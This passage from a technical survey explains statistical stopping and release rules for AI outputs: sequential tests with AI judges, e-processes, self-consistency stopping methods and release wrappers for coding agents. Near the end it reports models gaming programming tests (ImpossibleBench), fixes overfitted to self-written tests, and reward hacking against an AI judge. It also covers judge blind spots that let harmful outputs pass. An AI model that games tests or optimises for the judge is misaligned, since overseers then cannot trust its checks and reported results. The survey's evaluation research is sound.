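Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet when one AI judge scores the same output many times. It requires that, given the output's status, earlier verdicts don't help predict the next one.

Suppose a judge always passes 2% of harmful outputs, perhaps because they contain a kind of harm that it can't recognise, and passes each of the others 28.6% of the time. Its average pass rate on harmful outputs is still 30%, so a test that scored each output once would show nothing unusual. But the SPRT now releases 2.4% of harmful outputs, four times as many as before. Raising the upper threshold reduces only the 0.4 points that come from the other outputs, because the 2% pass however often the judge scores them.

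A judge's mistakes can raise the error rate even if they don't recur on every check. If half of harmful outputs pass 50% of the time and the other half pass 10% of the time, the average is again 30%, and the SPRT releases 5.7% of harmful outputs. In the extreme case, where the judge always gives the same verdict on the same output, the system uses five scores per release but has the error rates of a single score.

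In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, the verdicts were far more stable on some tasks than on others, which suggests that real judges have this problem. But those judges were comparing pairs of responses, so the results don't show how large the effect is for a verifier of harm.

More independent evidence has to come from a different judge or a different kind of check. A second model may catch what the first one misses, and running a program or looking up a cited source can expose an error that no reader of the output would notice. Suppose two scorers each always pass 2% of harmful outputs, and the system requires enough passes from both. If their blind spots are independent, the floor on missed harmful outputs falls from 2% to 0.04%. If they share half of their blind spots, as two models trained on similar data may well do, it falls only to about 1%.

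A system could also keep one judge and correct the likelihood ratio. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write the ratio with conditional probabilities, so that each factor compares the chances of the next score given all the earlier ones. Scores can then depend on each other, provided the form of the dependence is known. For the judge with a 2% blind spot, a harmful output that has passed four times passes a fifth time with probability 82%, so the fifth pass multiplies Λ by only 1.09. If the output passes every time, the corrected ratio peaks at 27 and never reaches 95, so the test does not release it. This correction requires knowing the size of the blind spot, which in practice nobody has measured.

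### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

Most statistical tests assume that the amount of data is fixed in advance. They report a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and reject the null if it is below some level such as 5%. The guarantee applies to one look. Suppose a system looks ten times, each time at fresh and independent data, and releases as soon as any look gives a p-value below 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm is

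1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Cho and Sun prove a version of this that does not need independence. If each look has at least a 5% chance of a false alarm whatever happened earlier, ten looks give at least a 39% chance of one or more false alarms. With unlimited looks, a false release is certain.

Repeated looks at accumulating data overlap heavily, so the error grows more slowly. For example, a system might score one output up to ten times with the verifier from the running example. After each score, it computes the p-value of all the verdicts so far under the hypothesis that the output is harmful, and releases the output if the p-value is at most 5%. This system releases 7.7% of harmful outputs within ten scores. That rate is far below 40%, but it already exceeds the 5% limit and keeps rising if the system is allowed more scores.

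Scientists have made the same mistake for decades. The statistician Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. They also quote a researcher who worked on a widely publicised study of "power posing" and recalled running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. The researcher said this "seemed like saving money" at the time, which is also the reason a system would stop scoring AI outputs early.

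### E-processes and Ville's inequality

One solution is to measure evidence in a way that allows for stopping at any moment. An e-process is a series of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, … computed from the data so far, with the property that

E[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ, if the null hypothesis is true

A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only what has happened so far. The system may stop because the evidence looks good, because the budget has run out or because the user has closed the window, and the expected value is still at most 1. Large values are therefore rare under the null. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 for a narrower class of processes, states how rare:

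P(E_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true

de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, derive it in one step. Let τ be the first time that E_t reaches 1/α. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has at most a probability α of reaching 1/α, and E_τ is such a quantity. The bound covers the whole run at once, so it makes no difference how often the system looks. An e-process that reaches 100 at any point has done something that happens at most 1% of the time under the null.

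Ramdas and colleagues explain this through betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each observation at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. The gambler can reinvest everything and quit at any time, but no strategy makes money on average against fair odds, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. If the gambler gets rich, the odds were probably not fair, so the null hypothesis is probably false.

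The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of each factor is the sum over all possible scores of p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x). The p₀ terms cancel, leaving the sum of p₁(x), which is 1. In the running example, a harmful output passes with probability 0.3, which triples the gambler's money, and fails with probability 0.7, which cuts it to a seventh. The average multiplier is therefore 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1.

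The definition also allows a null hypothesis to cover a range of pass rates, which describes harmful outputs better than a single rate does. If a harmful output passes with probability r, the average multiplier is 3r + (1 − r)/7, which is at most 1 when r is at most 0.3. The 1% limit therefore holds for any harmful output whose chance of passing each check is at most 30%, whatever the earlier verdicts were. For an output that passes half the time, the average multiplier is 1.57 and the limit fails, as seen in the 5.7% false release rate.

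A cautious designer could set the null pass rate at 50% instead. Each pass then multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and each fail by 0.2, and the 1% limit covers every harmful output that passes up to half the time. Release takes at least eight passes, and acceptable outputs need roughly twice as many scores as before. To cover harmful outputs that always pass, the null pass rate would have to be 100%, and then no pass would count in an output's favour.

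Evidence from several scorers can likewise be multiplied only if each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it. Two judges with the same blind spot violate this condition. Averaging is safer because, as Ramdas and colleagues point out, the average of several e-values (single quantities with an expected value of at most 1 under the null) is itself an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other. If each of two judges produces an e-value of 20, their product is 400, but it can be used only if the condition for multiplying holds. Their average is 20, which isn't enough for α = 0.01.

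### One threshold or two

Ville's inequality leads to a simpler test with a single threshold, 1/α. The system releases the output when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α and otherwise keeps scoring, so it never rejects an output. Statisticians call this a power-one test because an acceptable output eventually passes with probability 1 if the assumed pass rates are right.

For α = 0.01 the threshold is 100, compared with 95 in Wald's test. The difference hardly matters in the running example because both require five straight passes, or six passes with one fail. What matters is the missing lower threshold. A harmful output's ratio drifts towards zero and the scoring never ends, so the system needs some limit on the number of scores. With a limit of 30, the two tests compare as follows:

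| | Wald's two thresholds | Threshold 1/α, at most 30 scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful outputs released | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Acceptable outputs withheld | 1.9% | under 0.1% |
| Average scores, acceptable output | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Average scores, harmful output | 3.9 | 30 |

If 1% of outputs are harmful, the single threshold needs an average of 6.8 scores per output, compared with 6.3 for Wald's test, and it releases nearly all of the acceptable outputs that Wald's test rejects. If half are harmful, it needs 18 scores compared with 5, so the lower threshold is well worth having. A system can also use 1/α for release and give up on an output whenever further scoring no longer seems worthwhile. Giving up early never increases false release, so the system can guess when to stop without weakening that guarantee. However, the chance of withholding an acceptable output then has no bound unless the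 system sets a lower threshold such as β.

Both tests release 0.6% of harmful outputs although the limit is 1%, again because of overshoot. Changing the rule to four straight passes would raise false release to 1.1%, which is over the limit. Fischer and Ramdas found a way to use part of the unused allowance without breaking the limit. After four straight passes the ratio is 81, and a fifth would take it to 243 when 100 is enough. Their method caps the ratio at 100 after a pass and uses the excess to raise the ratio after a fail from 12 to 73. For a harmful output the average is still 81, so the process remains valid. After that fail, one more pass releases the output, while the original test would need two. The modified test never stops later than the original.

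A system with a fixed limit on the number of scores can instead lower the threshold. De la Peña and colleagues calculate the lower threshold for a test of a 50% pass rate against 60%, with α = 0.05 and at most 150 observations. The usual threshold of 20 gives a false alarm rate of 2.95% and detects the higher pass rate 64% of the time. A threshold of 13.15 raises these to 4.99% and 71%. With this lower threshold, the false alarm rate can exceed 5% if the system keeps scoring after the 150th observation.

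## Stopping when sampled answers agree

Wald's test requires independent draws from one distribution. Separate runs of a model on a fixed prompt meet this requirement, whereas repeated verdicts on one output tend to share the same mistakes. A stopping rule for self-consistency can therefore treat each sample's final answer as a vote and use only the vote counts to decide when to stop.

### Adaptive-Consistency

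Most later work builds on Adaptive-Consistency (ASC), which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues proposed in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023). After each sample, the rule counts the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and the runner-up, v₂, and ignores the rest. It treats every split between these two answers as equally likely beforehand, so the leader's true share of their combined votes follows a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1 once the votes are counted. Sampling stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half rises above 0.95.

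If all the votes agree, that probability is 1 − 0.5^(v₁ + 1). Three matching answers give 93.75% and a fourth gives 96.9%, so the rule stops after four. If the runner-up has one vote, five votes for the leader give 93.75% again, so the leader needs six. If the runner-up has two votes, the leader needs eight.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems with three models of the time. The rule used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than self-consistency with a fixed sample count, usually 40, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%.

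Lee and colleagues object that the rule checks its threshold after every sample without correcting for the repeated checks. The effect is large when two answers are almost tied. If a model gives each about half the time, the rule finds a leader with "95%" confidence within 40 samples in 42% of runs. In half of those, or 21% of all runs, the leader is the slightly less likely answer.

A Bayesian would reply that the 95% is an average over prompts. If the split between the top two answers were spread evenly across prompts, at least 95% of the declared leaders would be the true leaders, no matter how often the rule was applied during sampling. The objection therefore matters most where close votes are common. Even there, choosing the runner-up in a near-tie may not reduce accuracy much, since an answer with 49% of the votes is probably correct almost as often as one with 51%. This may be why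 accuracy barely fell in the tests.

### A sequential test on the top two answers

ConSol, Lee and colleagues' method, replaces the Beta rule with Wald's test. The null hypothesis is that the two most frequent answers are equally likely. In their worked example, the alternative is that the leader gets 60% of the votes that go to either answer, so each vote for the leader multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.2 and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.8.

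With ordinary error rates of 5% and 10%, Wald's upper threshold is 18, and the leader needs 16 straight votes to reach it. That is too slow to be useful. Lee and colleagues therefore set β, the tolerated chance of missing a dominant answer, to almost 1 − α. This moves both of Wald's thresholds close to 1, so the test can stop on weak evidence that no answer dominates. It returns the current leader either way. Their reason is that when the leader's share was below half, neither of the top two answers was likely to be correct, so more samples would have helped little. (For the actual tests, they give the alternative as 50.01%, at which a vote changes the ratio by only 0.02%.)

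ConSol saved more tokens than Adaptive-Consistency. With OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, ConSol used 84.8% fewer tokens than taking 40 samples per problem, and Adaptive-Consistency used 62.8% fewer. All three methods scored 90%. On graduate-level science questions with o3-mini at low effort, ConSol saved 86.2% and Adaptive-Consistency saved 70.1%, but ConSol's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 67.2% for Adaptive-Consistency and 68.2% for the full 40 samples.

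These savings don't come with Wald's guarantee. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) explains why the guarantee fails when the votes determine which answer is tested. Wald's proof needs both hypotheses fixed in advance. If a different answer takes the lead partway through, the accumulated ratio is evidence about the previous leader. Restarting the test after each change doesn't restore the guarantee either, because every restart adds another chance of error.

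### Adding prior knowledge or confidence

Adaptive-Consistency starts sampling with no information about how the model's answers to a prompt are distributed. A system that has already handled many similar prompts could do better. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) assumes that past data show how often the model gives its most frequent answer, its second most frequent and so on, but not which answers these are. Its rule stops sampling when the probability that the answer with the most votes so far is the model's most frequent answer reaches 1 − δ.

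With only two possible answers, the rule has a simple form. If the more frequent one has probability p, the system stops when the leader is ahead by at least

log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p/(1 − p))

votes, rounded up. For δ = 0.05, a lead of two is enough if p = 0.9, three if p = 0.8 and eight if p = 0.6. A wrong prior can be expensive, however. If the system assumes p = 0.8 but the true value for this prompt is 0.55, a lead of three belongs to the less frequent answer 35% of the time.

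With more answers, an exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the positions in the prior, and the number of matchings soon becomes unmanageable. Huang and colleagues prove that it is enough to track three counts: the votes for the leader, the votes for the runner-up, and all other votes combined. They call this L = 3. As δ approaches zero, it needs no more samples, to leading order, than the exact calculation. Tracking only the leader against everything else (L = 2) can be slower when the system is unsure which of several priors applies, because it doesn't record the gap between the top two.

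*CGES* (Confidence-Guided Early Stopping; Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to samples with high confidence. The confidence may be a reward model's score or may be calculated from the probabilities of the generated tokens. CGES scores each candidate answer by multiplying one factor per sample. A sample with confidence C contributes C to the answer it gives and (1 − C)/(K − 1) to each of the others, where K is the number of candidates, including a category for answers not yet seen. CGES then divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1, and stops sampling when the highest score passes a threshold γ.

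Suppose two samples give answer A with confidence 0.5 and one gives answer B with confidence 0.95. A majority vote returns A. With the extra category, K is 3, so B's score is 0.5/2 × 0.5/2 × 0.95 = 0.059 and A's is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05/2 = 0.006. After the scores are scaled to sum to 1, B's is 88%.

CGES thus aims for the correct answer rather than the most frequent one, and in theory the chance that a stopped answer is wrong is at most 1 − γ. This bound requires that confidence be calibrated, that the correct answer be among the candidates, and that the remaining probability be spread evenly over the wrong answers. The last condition fails whenever a model tends to repeat one particular wrong answer. In the example, B would still win if the 0.95 were an overconfident error. On five benchmarks, CGES cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage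 points of self-consistency's. If no answer passes the threshold before the budget runs out, CGES still returns the one with the highest score.

### Certificates for a leading answer

Several methods use e-processes to certify that an answer leads. Their error bounds hold for every prompt and need no prior, but the methods define "leads" differently.

The Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC) in *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) runs two tests, one comparing the leading answer with the runner-up and the other comparing it with all remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both tests' e-processes reach 1/ε. The second test is needed because any of the many rare answers might be more common than it has looked so far. The leader can pass both tests without an absolute majority. For example, a 40% share is enough if the runner-up has 35% and the remaining answers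 total 25%, because the leader is ahead in both comparisons.

The MMC keeps its evidence when a different answer takes the lead. Its proof assumes that in every round the current leader is no more likely than its rival, so it does not cover a run where the lead passes from the truly most frequent answer to another one.

Singh and Chowdhury's rule, E-RWSC, avoids this by keeping a separate e-process for each answer. It certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, meaning a probability above one half. The rule divides the permitted error α among answers in order of first appearance, giving half to the first, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third. For α = 5%, the first answer needs evidence of 40, the second 120 and the third 240. An answer's first appearance doesn't count towards its evidence, and each later matching vote can at most double it, so even a unanimous run takes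 at least seven samples, compared with four for Adaptive-Consistency.

E-RWSC sets the size of its bets using a reward model's scores for earlier samples. Accurate scores speed up certification and inaccurate ones slow it down, but neither affects the error bound. The reward model also chooses which of the samples with the certified answer to return. In the paper's tests, 94.5% of the answers that E-RWSC certified before the budget ran out were correct, compared with 88.9% for the MMC.

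Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, certify only that an answer is more frequent than any other single answer. The difficulty is that a still more frequent one might not have appeared yet. CITE therefore stops when two conditions hold:

1. An e-process comparing the chosen answer with the runner-up reaches 3/ε.
2. A lower bound on the chosen answer's probability is above an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer.

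The factor of 3 comes from dividing ε equally among the e-process and the two bounds. With ε = 0.05, no unseen answer can plausibly have a probability above 35% after 12 samples, 12% after 50 or 7% after 100. CITE also requires the system to choose the answer before the test begins. The system can use a few pilot samples to choose it, as long as the test excludes them.

The table shows which methods can be expected to certify the leading answer if sampling goes on long enough:

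| Shares of the model's answers | MMC | E-RWSC | CITE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20%, 10%, and 70 answers with 1% each | No | No | Yes |

The last row is realistic for hard problems with free-form answers. Ota and colleagues tested olympiad-level science problems on which one model gave about 250 distinct answers per problem. With up to 1,024 samples, CITE certified about twice as many answers as the MMC. On emergency-room decisions, where another model's answers mostly agreed, CITE certified at least 98% with about 12 samples on average.

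These guarantees are expensive when the vote is close. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of samples that the MMC needs as

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² · log(1/ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers. For ε = 0.05, shares of 60% and 30% take about 60 samples, and shares of 45% and 40% take about 2,000. On 500 competition mathematics problems with a limit of 100 samples and ε = 0.1, the MMC drew 74.9 on average from a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was 62.2%, the same as with all 100. Raising ε to 0.4 lowered the average only to 73.1, which suggests that many prompts ran to the limit under either setting. A saving of a quarter is small beside that of Adaptive-Consistency, and a system that cares only about average accuracy has little reason to pay for the certificate.

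### Votes that are not independent

All of this assumes separate runs. To save compute, some systems generate one opening stretch of reasoning and sample many continuations from it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, show that a certificate based on votes from these continuations applies only to the opening the system drew. For example, a model might start with a good plan 70% of the time and a bad plan otherwise. The good plan leads to the right answer in 90% of continuations, and the bad plan leads to the same wrong answer in 90%. Separate runs give the right answer 66% of the time. But if all the votes come from one opening, about 30% of batches will certify the wrong answer, whatever the value of ε, and adding continuations only makes the certificate come sooner.

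Someone can make a similar mistake by using certificates for single prompts to support a claim about a model in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe picked an answer to each prompt from pilot samples of Claude Haiku 4.5, then tested whether that answer had a majority in new samples. On competition mathematics, the chosen answer received only about 42% of the new votes on average, but the test still certified a majority on 24% of prompts. Each certificate may be right about its own prompt, but together they don't show that the model answers competition problems consistently. On grade-school problems, the distinction made no practical difference because the chosen answer received about 98% of the votes.

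### Getting more from each sample

Counting votes discards much of the information in each sample. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for every option and then draws one. One trace (the reasoning text that leads up to an answer) might give options A to D probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. A vote count records only the option drawn, which could well be A. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses all four probabilities. Its rule, ASC-D, bets on the difference between the leader's probability and each rival's, and stops when the evidence against every rival is strong enough. Like the vote-based rules, it bounds the chance of returning an answer other than the model's most frequent one.

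The benefit of using the model's probabilities depends on how much the traces differ. For average shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and an error limit of 5%, the formulas imply that a rule using only votes needs roughly 420 samples. About 31 would be enough if every trace gave exactly these probabilities, but they would add nothing to the vote if every trace committed fully to one option. On a broad multiple-choice test with three small open models, ASC-D used 46.4% to 95.6% fewer samples than rules based on votes, with the largest savings on the closest questions. ASC-D needs the model's probabilities and a known list of options, so it doesn't suit free-form answers or services that return only text.

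Another approach is to make the samples reach the answer in more varied ways. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, alternate between solutions reasoned out in words and short programs that compute the answer, and stop when a worded solution and a program give the same answer. Worded solutions tend to contain arithmetic errors, while programs tend to set up the problem wrongly, so the two seldom fail in the same way. Two samples were enough on 78.6% of tasks, and the method used 9.3 times fewer samples overall than self-consistency.

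Agreement between the two kinds was "safe" at least 99% of the time in the calibration data. An answer counts as safe if it is correct or if the full set of samples would also have been wrong. The figure therefore measures how rarely early stopping makes the answer worse, and a wrong answer on which both methods agree can count as safe.

### Stopping before the samples are finished

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a system that runs hundreds of traces in parallel could save more tokens by stopping them all partway. But a trace's current answer may change before the trace finishes, so it is not a draw from the model's final answers, and the certificates above don't apply.

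Stopping once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks can greatly reduce accuracy. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such rule, Parallel-Probe, cut an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 70% to 35% on HMMT, a hard mathematics competition. On one problem, 89% of traces initially gave the same wrong answer, which stayed in the lead until the middle of generation and was overtaken by the correct answer only later. The early lead was stable because most traces had not yet reached the step that would change their answer.

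MARS asks instead whether the traces still running could overturn the lead. It works as follows:

1. It runs 16 warm-up traces to the end. From these it fits a small statistical model that predicts whether a trace will change its answer, using how far the trace has run, its confidence and the trend in that confidence, how often its answer has changed, and how long the current answer has lasted.
2. At regular checkpoints, it probes each running trace by adding an instruction to stop thinking and answer. It records the answer, deletes the probe and lets the trace continue from where it was.
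3. It counts the current answers as votes and estimates, for each running trace, the probability q that the final answer will differ.
4. For each challenger, it works out the expected loss of margin if switching traces did as much damage as possible. A trace that supports the leader costs 2q, because the leader could lose a vote and the challenger gain it. A trace that supports a third answer costs q. A trace that supports the challenger counts as −q, because a switch would take away one of the challenger's votes.
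5. It stops if the leader's margin over every challenger is at least this loss. One of the challengers is an imaginary new answer with no votes yet.

Suppose 512 traces are running, with 300 votes for the leader, 150 for the main challenger and 62 for other answers, so the leader's margin is 150. If each trace has a 10% chance of switching, the expected loss of margin is 60 − 15 + 6 = 51, and the system can stop. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is about 154, which is more than the margin, so the system has to continue. The vote count alone is therefore not enough to decide whether stopping is safe.

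Chen and colleagues prove that the stopped answer matches the vote of the completed traces with probability at least 1 − δ if the switching probabilities are exactly right and traces switch independently given what the system has seen. The proof also adds an allowance for bad luck to the loss. With δ = 0.05, the allowance is 97 votes in this example, so the 10% case only just passes, at 148 against 150. The version they tested has no formal guarantee because it leaves out the allowance, estimates the switching probabilities, and shrinks the worst-case losses by an amount fitted to the warm-up traces. It shrinks them because real switches scatter over many answers.

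In simulations that drew 512-trace runs from stored outputs, MARS saved 25–47% of tokens across three models and three mathematics competitions, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. The token counts include the warm-up traces but not the short answers to probes. When Chen and colleagues tuned Parallel-Probe to keep its accuracy, its savings fell to 4% or less. Each competition has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but a fall from 70% to 35% means about ten fewer problems solved.

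### When the most frequent answer is wrong

Apart from CGES, which depends on calibrated confidence, these rules are designed to return the answer that would win the vote if sampling continued, so a fast stop is evidence of consistency and only indirectly of correctness. Singh and Chowdhury point out that a confidently mistaken model's answer is certified quickly. By their formula, with α = 5%, an answer that the model gives 90% of the time takes about 8 samples to certify, and one that it gives 60% of the time takes about 150, whether or not either is correct.

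That indirect evidence is often useful. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the leading answer's margin over the runner-up was smaller and more variable on harder mathematics problems, although the models had no access to the difficulty labels. On average, a model is therefore more likely to fail on problems where the vote is close. But when a model's most probable answer is wrong, drawing more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

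In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often voting does harm by comparing a vote over five samples with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. They tested models with at most about a billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks. Voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3–10.5% of prompts, and a wrong answer into a right one on 4–12.5%. The gains outweighed the losses in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, a compressed model on competition problems, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. This drop is six prompts out of 200 in a single run, so it is weaker evidence that voting can do harm than the sizeable share of right answers turned wrong across all the settings.

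In 80–90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. In 42–67% of them, the correct answer was among the samples but lost the vote. A rule that abstained when the lead was this small, or returned the model's single best guess instead, would have avoided most of this harm. An answer with two votes out of five would not have passed any of the certificates, although a system that falls back on the leading answer when its budget runs out would still return it. Large models may behave differently, and Yang and colleagues make no claim about them or about votes with more than five samples.

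A harmful answer is harder to catch when it wins by a large majority, because only a close vote warns of a possible error. Suppose a chatbot is asked whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the correct answer is no. If the model wrongly says yes in 30% of samples, a vote over five samples lowers the chance of a harmful reply to 16%. If it says yes in 70%, the vote raises the chance to 84%, and a certificate would eventually raise it to nearly 100%. The vote counts alone can't distinguish this prompt from one where yes is correct, so catching the error requires outside evidence, such as a scorer, a reference source or a person.

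## Release rules for systems that revise their output until it passes

Votes from separate runs can be treated as independent because no run uses another's output. A coding agent, by contrast, writes a program, runs some tests, reads the errors and writes a new version. Each version depends on feedback about the earlier ones, so the scores are not independent. They are not exchangeable either, meaning that their order matters, because a score on the eighth attempt may follow a different distribution from a score on the first.

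A pass after revision can also be weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix bugs in real software projects and checked the fixes with tests that the same model had written from the bug reports. Of the 229 fixes that passed these tests on the first attempt, 22% failed the fuller hidden tests. The model then used the test results to revise the fixes that had not passed. Another 22 passed after revision, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. This sample is small, and revision may not be the whole cause, because bugs whose first fix fails the tests are probably harder. But a rule that gives every pass the same weight will release too many of the revised fixes.

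Wald's test could in principle handle this with likelihood ratios that take all earlier scores into account, but nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate those ratios for a real agent. Cho and Sun replace the ratios with a comparison to past failures. They call their method a release wrapper because it is added around an existing system without changing the model or the scorer.

### A limit on releases for unsolvable tasks

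Cho and Sun limit to α the chance of any release on a task that the system can't reliably solve. The system here is the model and the scorer together, so a task may be solvable for one system and unsolvable for another. This target ignores wrong outputs released on solvable tasks, although a user who receives a wrong program gains nothing from the fact that the system would have got it right three steps later. Selective risk counts those outputs too, and the target limits it as follows:

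selective risk ≤ q + (1 − q) · π₀α / (π₀α + (1 − π₀)ρ)

where π₀ is the share of tasks that are unsolvable, ρ is the share of solvable tasks on which the system releases something, and q is the share of those releases that are wrong. The fraction is the largest share of releases that can come from unsolvable tasks, all of which are wrong.

Suppose that 17% of tasks are unsolvable, α is 10% and ρ is 77%. Unsolvable tasks then account for at most 2.6% of releases. If q is zero, selective risk is also at most 2.6%. If q is 5%, the limit rises to 7.5%, and lowering α can reduce it by only about a third. Too much caution on solvable tasks raises the share of releases that can come from unsolvable ones. If ρ drops to 10% and α stays the same, that share can reach 17%.

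### Turning scores into evidence

Cho and Sun tested the wrapper on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote ten programs in sequence for each problem. The score was the share of 30 visible tests that a program passed, and a program counted as correct if it passed another 70 hidden tests. The method has four steps:

1. Before deployment, run the system on other problems and collect the wrong programs. Keep the highest-scoring 55% as a reference pool. This gave 170 programs, of which 24 had passed all 30 visible tests.
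2. During a run, compare each new score with the pool of n programs by computing p = (1 + number of pool scores at or above the new one) / (n + 1).
3. Multiply the evidence so far, which starts at 1, by a betting function f(p) = c · p^(−0.7), capped when p is very small. The constant c makes f average 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here it is about 0.41.
4. Release the current program once the evidence reaches 1/α. Abstain if that hasn't happened after ten programs.

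If p behaves as a valid p-value at every step, whatever happened earlier, the evidence is an e-process and the limit of α holds. The scores in the study translate into evidence as follows:

| Visible tests passed | p | Evidence multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 30 | 0.146 | 1.56 |
| 29 of 30 | 0.216 | 1.19 |
| 26 of 30 | 0.298 | 0.95 |
| No more than any program in the pool | 1 | 0.41 |

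Even a perfect score is weak evidence that a program is correct, because 24 wrong programs in the pool also had one. With α = 0.10, the system needs at least six perfect scores before it can release its output.

One of the problems, Mbpp/598, is to write a function that recognises Armstrong numbers, such as 153, which equals 1³ + 5³ + 3³. The first program was wrong but passed 26 of the 30 visible tests, and the evidence fell to 0.95. The second program was correct and passed all 30, as did every later one. The evidence rose to 1.5 after the second program, then to 2.3, 3.6, 5.6 and 8.7. It reached 13.6 after the seventh program, which the wrapper released. The system generated five more programs after its first correct one.

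On another problem, Mbpp/643, correct and wrong programs alternated. The eighth program was wrong, and the evidence stood at 8.9, below the threshold of 10. The ninth was correct, and the wrapper released it. Wrong programs had supplied part of the evidence, and a slightly higher score at any earlier step could have made the wrapper release the eighth program instead. The evidence concerns whether the system can solve the task, but the wrapper returns whichever program is current when the evidence reaches the threshold.

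The size of the pool greatly affects how long this takes. If Cho and Sun had kept the top 65% of wrong programs, the pool would have held more low scores, each perfect score would have counted for more, and four perfect scores would have been enough instead of six. They rejected that pool after checking it on ten other unsolved problems, where the p-value was 0.20 or less for 19 of 88 wrong programs, or 21.6%. A valid p-value should be that low at most 20% of the time, so the larger pool exceeded the limit by about two programs.

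### When past failures are a poor guide

The guarantee depends on a condition that Cho and Sun call failure-side calibration dominance. On a task the system can't solve, the next output must be no more likely to reach any given score than a random member of the pool. This must hold at every step, whatever the earlier outputs and scores were.

The assumption fails when a scorer consistently gives high scores to wrong answers on a particular task. Problem Mbpp/74 requires a program to check whether two lists follow the same pattern. All ten programs were wrong, yet each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Only 36 of the 170 programs in the pool (21%) scored that high. If the assumption held, the chance of ten such scores in a row would be about two in ten million. The pool mixes failures from many problems, but the fault behind these ten scores was specific to one problem and recurred every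 time.

The limit of ten programs prevented a false release in this run, which Cho and Sun present as an example of safe abstention because the evidence had reached only 5.5 when the run ended. The evidence was growing by 19% with each program, so the wrapper would have released a wrong program if the limit had been 14. A user who raised the limit to give the system more time would have lost that protection.

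Feedback can also violate the assumption. If the pool contains mostly first attempts, but the deployed system reads the failing tests and revises its program to pass them, its failures may score higher than those in the pool. The bug fixes that passed only after revision show how large this effect could be. The pool should therefore come from complete runs of the deployed system's loop, with the same feedback.

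Some models also exploit the tests deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any model that passes has cheated. GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on one version, while 14% of programs in the MBPP+ pool had a perfect score. The tasks are quite different, but a pool like that would be far too lenient for a model that games its tests half the time.

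A pool of collected failures can also go out of date. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics with a reward from an AI judge that could not see the correct answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Using failures collected before that training would badly underestimate the scores of failures produced after it.

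For small errors in the p-values, Cho and Sun give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the largest gap, at any step, between the true and assumed probabilities of any set of p-values, and let M be the largest value that f can take. The chance of a release on an unsolvable task within T steps is then at most

α(1 + Mε)^T

With α = 0.05, M = 3, ε = 0.02 and T = 10, the bound is 0.05 × 1.06^10, or about 0.09. After 50 steps it is 0.92, which is too loose to be useful. Lowering M slows this growth, but it also slows the accumulation of evidence, and at M = 1 the evidence could never rise above its starting value. The bound is also no help in a case like Mbpp/74, where ε is close to 1, because with α = 0.10 it exceeds 100% within three steps.

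### What the MBPP+ study found

The final test used 178 problems. At least one of the ten programs was correct on 148 of them. Cho and Sun treated the other 30 as unsolvable, although an eleventh attempt might have solved some of them.

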